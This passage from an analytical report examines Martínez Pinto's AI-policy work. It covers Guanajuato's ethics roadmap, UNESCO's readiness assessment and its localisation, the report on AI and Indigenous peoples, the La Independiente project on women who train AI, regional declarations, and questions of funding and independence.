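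Evidence for the second phase is thin. None of these accounts mentions an ethics committee, an observatory or a common data policy. The OECD entry, added in September 2026, still lists larger pilots of responsible AI in public services as future work. The state may have created a committee without announcing it, but residents can't bring concerns to a committee they don't know exists. The closest thing to a shared data policy is a plan for an "open state", which the government is preparing with the UN's economic commission for the region. *Inicia Guanajuato política de Estado para ampliar acceso a información pública* (Reyes Colín, 2026) describes the plan as a way to widen public access to information. It could one day support a register of AI systems, but giving the public access to information is different from setting rules for sharing personal data between agencies.

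After two years, Guanajuato has mainly done the parts of the plan that are popular and restrict agencies little. Even that progress may not be due to the roadmap, since the companies had their own reasons to offer courses and the state might have accepted the courses anyway.

### Other states

There is no good evidence that other Mexican states have followed Guanajuato, as Martínez Pinto hoped they would. Jalisco adopted its policy in the same year as the roadmap and drew on its own experience with AI projects. In July 2026 San Luis Potosí opened a public discussion on AI regulation, but *Ricardo Gallardo abre diálogo sobre inteligencia artificial en San Luis Potosí* (Torres, 2026) describes its subjects as digital rights and freedom of expression, which are only loosely related to rules for public agencies.

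The nearest parallel is in the municipality of Querétaro, which announced in August 2026 that it wanted an ethics regulation for AI within its own administration. El Economista published the municipality's own text as *Busca Querétaro regulación de IA con creación de reglamento* (2026), in which the city says it hopes to be a pioneer of local regulation. If it passes the regulation, its officials will have rules to follow, rather than recommendations like those in Guanajuato.

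## What has she contributed to regional and international AI policy?

Outside Guanajuato, Martínez Pinto has mostly contributed through reports and projects with partners. She co-wrote two reports for UNESCO, one on AI and Indigenous peoples and one on UNESCO's method for assessing countries, and the Baker Institute's May 2025 report on AI and work. Her organisation helped run La Independiente, the project in which it interviewed women who do online piecework that trains AI. International bodies have published and cited some of this work, but there is little evidence that a government changed a policy because of it.

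### Measuring a country's readiness

The Readiness Assessment Methodology (RAM) is a questionnaire for judging how prepared a country is to apply UNESCO's recommendation on AI ethics. *Metodología de evaluación del estadio de preparación* (UNESCO, 2023) divides the questions into five areas, which are law, society and culture, the economy, science and education, and technology. Some answers are numbers, such as the share of schools with internet access or the distance to the nearest data centre, while others need judgement. For example, if a country has an AI strategy, the assessors must find out whether the strategy has a budget and whether anyone monitors the results.

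UNESCO first seeks support from senior politicians so that ministries will cooperate with the assessment. An independent consultant or research group then carries it out with a national team from ministries, universities, civil society and companies. Near the end, the team presents a draft to a wider group for comment. The government then gets a country report and a roadmap of the institutions it should create or improve. UNESCO does not use the results to rank countries, and a government can repeat the assessment later to measure its progress.

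The RAM covers a whole country, while a companion tool, the ethical impact assessment, covers individual AI systems. One RAM question is whether the government tells citizens when an AI system profiles them in a public service. Even a careful national team could answer it without learning that a dropout model in one state relied on a general privacy notice.

UNESCO's assessment of Mexico, *Evaluación del estadío de preparación de la inteligencia artificial*, appeared in 2024. Elena Estavillo led the work with a team from the organisation Centro-i, and more than 250 people and organisations contributed. The assessment reports that Mexico ranked above 13 other OECD members in a 2017 index of governments' readiness for AI, but that all 13 had overtaken it by 2023. Mexico had no national AI strategy, and a 2022 study found that 20 of its 32 states had no digital policy.

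The assessment's 24 main recommendations are sequenced, starting with mapping the AI sector and ending with the national strategy. Estavillo's team warned that legal changes made without a shared diagnosis might not have their intended effects. Legislators have since introduced dozens of separate AI bills, so the assessment has not brought much order to the process.

### Fitting the method to local conditions

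In February 2026 UNESCO published *Context Matters: Localising UNESCO's Readiness Assessment Methodology*, by Adya Danaditya, Shazade Jameson, José Antonio Guridi and Martínez Pinto. As its title indicates, the paper is about adapting the methodology to the places that use it. Guridi had already worked on assessments in the Dominican Republic and Cambodia, according to the *News & Updates* page of his website. In March 2026 he helped run consultations in Honduras and Panama. The four in Panama drew more than 100 people and were held in Chitré and Chiriquí as well as the capital. Martínez Pinto had relevant experience from the Guanajuato roadmap, which applied UNESCO's recommendation to a single state.

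The questionnaire needs adapting partly because it measures a country's AI talent by the share of LinkedIn members who have AI skills or jobs. In a country where LinkedIn members are mostly office workers in the capital, that share could be far higher than in the workforce as a whole. The questionnaire also includes the country's position in a skills ranking from Coursera, which sells online courses.

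UNESCO lets a team use local data when an international dataset does not cover its country, even if the figures are not fully comparable. Local data give a better picture of that country but make it harder to learn from neighbouring countries, and such learning is another aim of the method. UNESCO also adjusts each assessment to the available budget, which affects how well it fits local conditions. A team with little money might consult people only in the capital.

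Another problem is that governments may already be using AI by the time their readiness is assessed. *Reading AI Readiness Backwards* (2026), a report from the UN Development Programme (UNDP), draws on 26 national assessments made with a different tool to examine what readiness means once adoption is under way. Mexico is in that position, since its agencies started using AI without waiting for a strategy. An assessment there would be more useful if it also listed the systems already in use and recommended which to test first.

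### The report on Indigenous peoples

PIT Policy Lab worked with UNESCO from 2021 to 2023 on a report about AI and Indigenous peoples. Martínez Pinto calls it the first Spanish-language document on the subject to focus on Latin America and the Caribbean. She writes that outside developers run many of the AI projects involving Indigenous communities and usually leave out the communities' leaders. The report argues that the communities should lead.

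By her account, however, the report rests on an extensive literature review, and her article mentions no interviews or workshops with Indigenous communities. In *Shaping the Future*, a blog post about the report, Le Fevre Cervini describes it as a collaborative effort involving those communities, but Martínez Pinto, as a co-author, was in a better position to know. Communities may still have commented on drafts. But the report distinguishes work *for* Indigenous peoples from work *of* Indigenous peoples, and a literature review by two authors is closer to the first.

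A literature review is a reasonable way to collect cases, compare what went wrong in them and find recurring arguments. It can support the claim that some developers have used Indigenous languages without consent, because one well-documented case is enough. It also saves communities from answering questions that researchers have already asked them.

A review of published work gives much weaker support for claims about how common a problem is. University researchers publish papers about their projects, while a community that builds a dictionary app for its own children may never write about it. A review would then overcount projects run by outsiders and undercount those run by communities. It is even weaker evidence of what communities want. In its press release, UNESCO (2023) connected the report to the data sovereignty of more than 800 Indigenous peoples. They are unlikely to agree on whether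 a company should be able to train a translation system on their language, or at what price, and the only way to learn what they want is to ask them.

The report's main recommendation does not depend on those missing answers. Not knowing what a community wants is a good reason for outsiders to let the community decide. The more specific advice, such as promoting AI to preserve languages, needs agreement from the people who speak them.

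López, Rios Bellagamba and Brenes (2020) quote the UNESCO report on AI and Indigenous peoples in a post on the Inter-American Development Bank's blog, updated in 2024. This is evidence that the report's ideas reached a large lender, but not that the bank changed how it funds projects.

### The women who train AI

La Independiente took more than two years. PIT Policy Lab's partners on the project were Puentech Lab and research groups at Northeastern University and Mexico's national university. Most of the women they interviewed wanted to learn from experienced workers how to handle tasks, build skills and manage their money. The team built a platform that connects workers and two web plugins, one to help a worker present herself to clients and one to manage her messages with them. The A+ Alliance, whose feminist AI network selected the project, described plans for a chatbot with the personality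 of Latin American heroines that would suggest other women to contact.

The interviews are good evidence of what these women needed, but they can't show whether men earned more for the same tasks, because the team interviewed only women. Unequal pay came up at a two-day policy forum, and the project's call for pay audits was sensible because the platforms hold records that could show whether there is a gap. The project also recommended training for clients, mentoring, and incentives for employers who hire and promote fairly. All of these measures are voluntary, and a platform that profits from low pay has little reason to look for a pay gap.

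Even basic facts about this workforce are uncertain. The A+ Alliance writes that one in five crowd workers is a woman. De los Santos, Savage and colleagues, including Martínez Pinto, write in their paper on the platform that Latin American workers, especially women, make up a large portion of the workforce. The two statements may refer to different regions. Williams, De Los Santos and colleagues (2025) note in *Data Enrichment Work and AI Labor in Latin America and the Caribbean* that most earlier research covered the United States and India. They surveyed 100 workers in 16 countries of the region, about six per country, which is too few to compare countries.

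The recommendations are for platforms, but governments also buy AI that depends on this labour. SATPE probably needed little of it, because the ministry had records of which pupils had left school. A chatbot or a speech-recognition system is more likely to depend on people who labelled recordings or removed violent text. A ministry could ask bidders who did that work, what those workers earned and how they could complain. A local supplier that builds on a foreign company's model may not know the answers, and one Mexican state buys too little to make the foreign company provide them. These questions would have more effect if many governments put them in their contracts.

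### Guidance or binding rules

In the summer of 2026, governments and civil society groups in the region each set out their AI policy goals, and the governments' plan is close to Martínez Pinto's approach. *Latin America unites on ethical AI roadmap* (2026), a SciDev.Net article, reports that more than 20 countries approved the Santo Domingo Declaration at a ministerial summit on 25 and 26 June. The declaration's roadmap for 2026–2027 covers regulation, work, vulnerable groups, the environment and infrastructure. Planned actions include a guide for responding to disinformation, an open course on AI skills, and training on including gender in public policy. A permanent working group will monitor progress, and ministers will meet every year.

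Gisselle Burbano, who leads UNESCO's AI ethics work in the region, said the best measure of success would be how many countries turn the commitments into policy. It is too early to judge the plan by that measure. Federico Lecumberry, a machine-learning professor in Uruguay, noted that the agreement does not contain the word "sovereignty".

That word is in the title of the civil society paper, Globethics' *Una gobernanza de la IA justa, soberana e inclusiva* (2026). Globethics, an international ethics organisation, consulted 30 civil society and academic organisations and presented their position to a UN meeting on AI governance in July. The paper calls for:

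- binding international rules on AI
- impact assessments before a system goes into use
- independent regulators that can audit and punish
- public registers of the AI systems that governments use
- ways for people to complain and get compensation

It also asks states to ban some uses outright, including social scoring, mass biometric surveillance and predictive policing based on profiles.

There is no good evidence that Martínez Pinto helped shape either the paper or the governments' roadmap. Neither she nor PIT Policy Lab is among the paper's named contributors or its 18 endorsing organisations, though they may have taken part in the survey, since the paper does not name everyone who was consulted. SciDev.Net does not mention them in connection with the roadmap, but a short news article leaves out most of the people involved in a summit.

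The two approaches overlap. Globethics asks governments to use the RAM to identify their most important gaps, and counts 14 countries in the region that have completed or published one. Paola Galvez Callirgos, who coordinated and edited the paper, ran a UNESCO training course for officials in Paraguay with Guridi, Martínez Pinto's co-author. The paper also turns a principle Martínez Pinto shares on Indigenous data into specific rules. Developers would need a community's free, prior and informed consent before using its language or culture, and would have to share any profits. A representative of the Kichwa Institute of Science, Technology and Humanities in Ecuador helped with the drafting and review.

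The paper's bans would probably not cover SATPE, since teachers and head teachers decide what to do with the list. But its rules would have required the ministry to assess the model's effects before sending the first list to schools, enter it in a public register and give parents a way to challenge a rating. Martínez Pinto's team instead advised the ministry on these matters, and the ministry could choose what to do with the advice.

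Her approach let the team test an unfinished model, which the ministry might have refused to a group campaigning against the system. But such access depends on an invitation, and the agencies with the most to hide are the least likely to offer one. For those agencies, the civil society paper's approach is better. It is expensive, though, because a regulator needs people who can audit a model, and Guanajuato's officials said they lacked even basic rules for buying one. Training like hers would help supply those people, so it would still be useful to a government that wanted binding rules.

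### Money and independence

Martínez Pinto writes that organisations led by women and under-represented groups in the Global South struggle to find money beyond seed funding. Her own projects fit this description. The USAID-funded work in Guanajuato lasted about eight months. La Independiente came through a research network supported by Canada's International Development Research Centre, according to PIT Policy Lab's *Incorporación de la perspectiva de género en el trabajo colectivo de IA*. The network runs calls for research projects and trials. A grant from such a call can pay for a prototype, but a platform for workers also needs someone to fix faults, remove abusive messages and attract new members for years.

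USAID's closure in 2025, two years after the Guanajuato project ended, removed the most obvious source of money for a follow-up. If the ministry now wanted the same partners to test the current version of SATPE for gender bias, someone else would have to pay, as they would for new editions of the ethics guide and checklist. Universities can offer more continuity. Researchers at Northeastern were still publishing on the region's crowd workers in 2025, after the platform's prototype was due.

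Reliance on donors can also affect what an organisation publishes. A group that needs another grant has a reason to present its last project as a success, and so does the donor that paid for it. This may be part of why the partners' accounts of SATPE leave out the details needed to judge the result. There is no direct evidence of pressure, and short project summaries often omit such details. A donor could reduce the problem by requiring grantees to publish full test results, including bad ones.

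Martínez Pinto also has a connection to Microsoft, which sells AI to governments. Her biography lists a responsible AI fellowship from the Stimson Center and Microsoft. The company describes the programme as one way it gets feedback from people around the world. Microsoft also provides much of the AI training for Guanajuato's public employees. None of this shows that Microsoft has influenced her advice, and her 2023 report criticises OpenAI, another large AI company, by name. But an official who asks her whether to buy a Microsoft product should know about the fellowship.

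Governments could fund the work themselves, and that funding might last longer than a seed grant. But PIT Policy Lab would then depend on the agencies whose systems it examines, and an agency could refuse to renew a contract after an embarrassing finding. Globethics calls for civil society to have independent funding and the power to request an audit when a system poses serious risks. Until such funding exists, a contract could at least let the outside team publish a model's error rates without the agency's approval.
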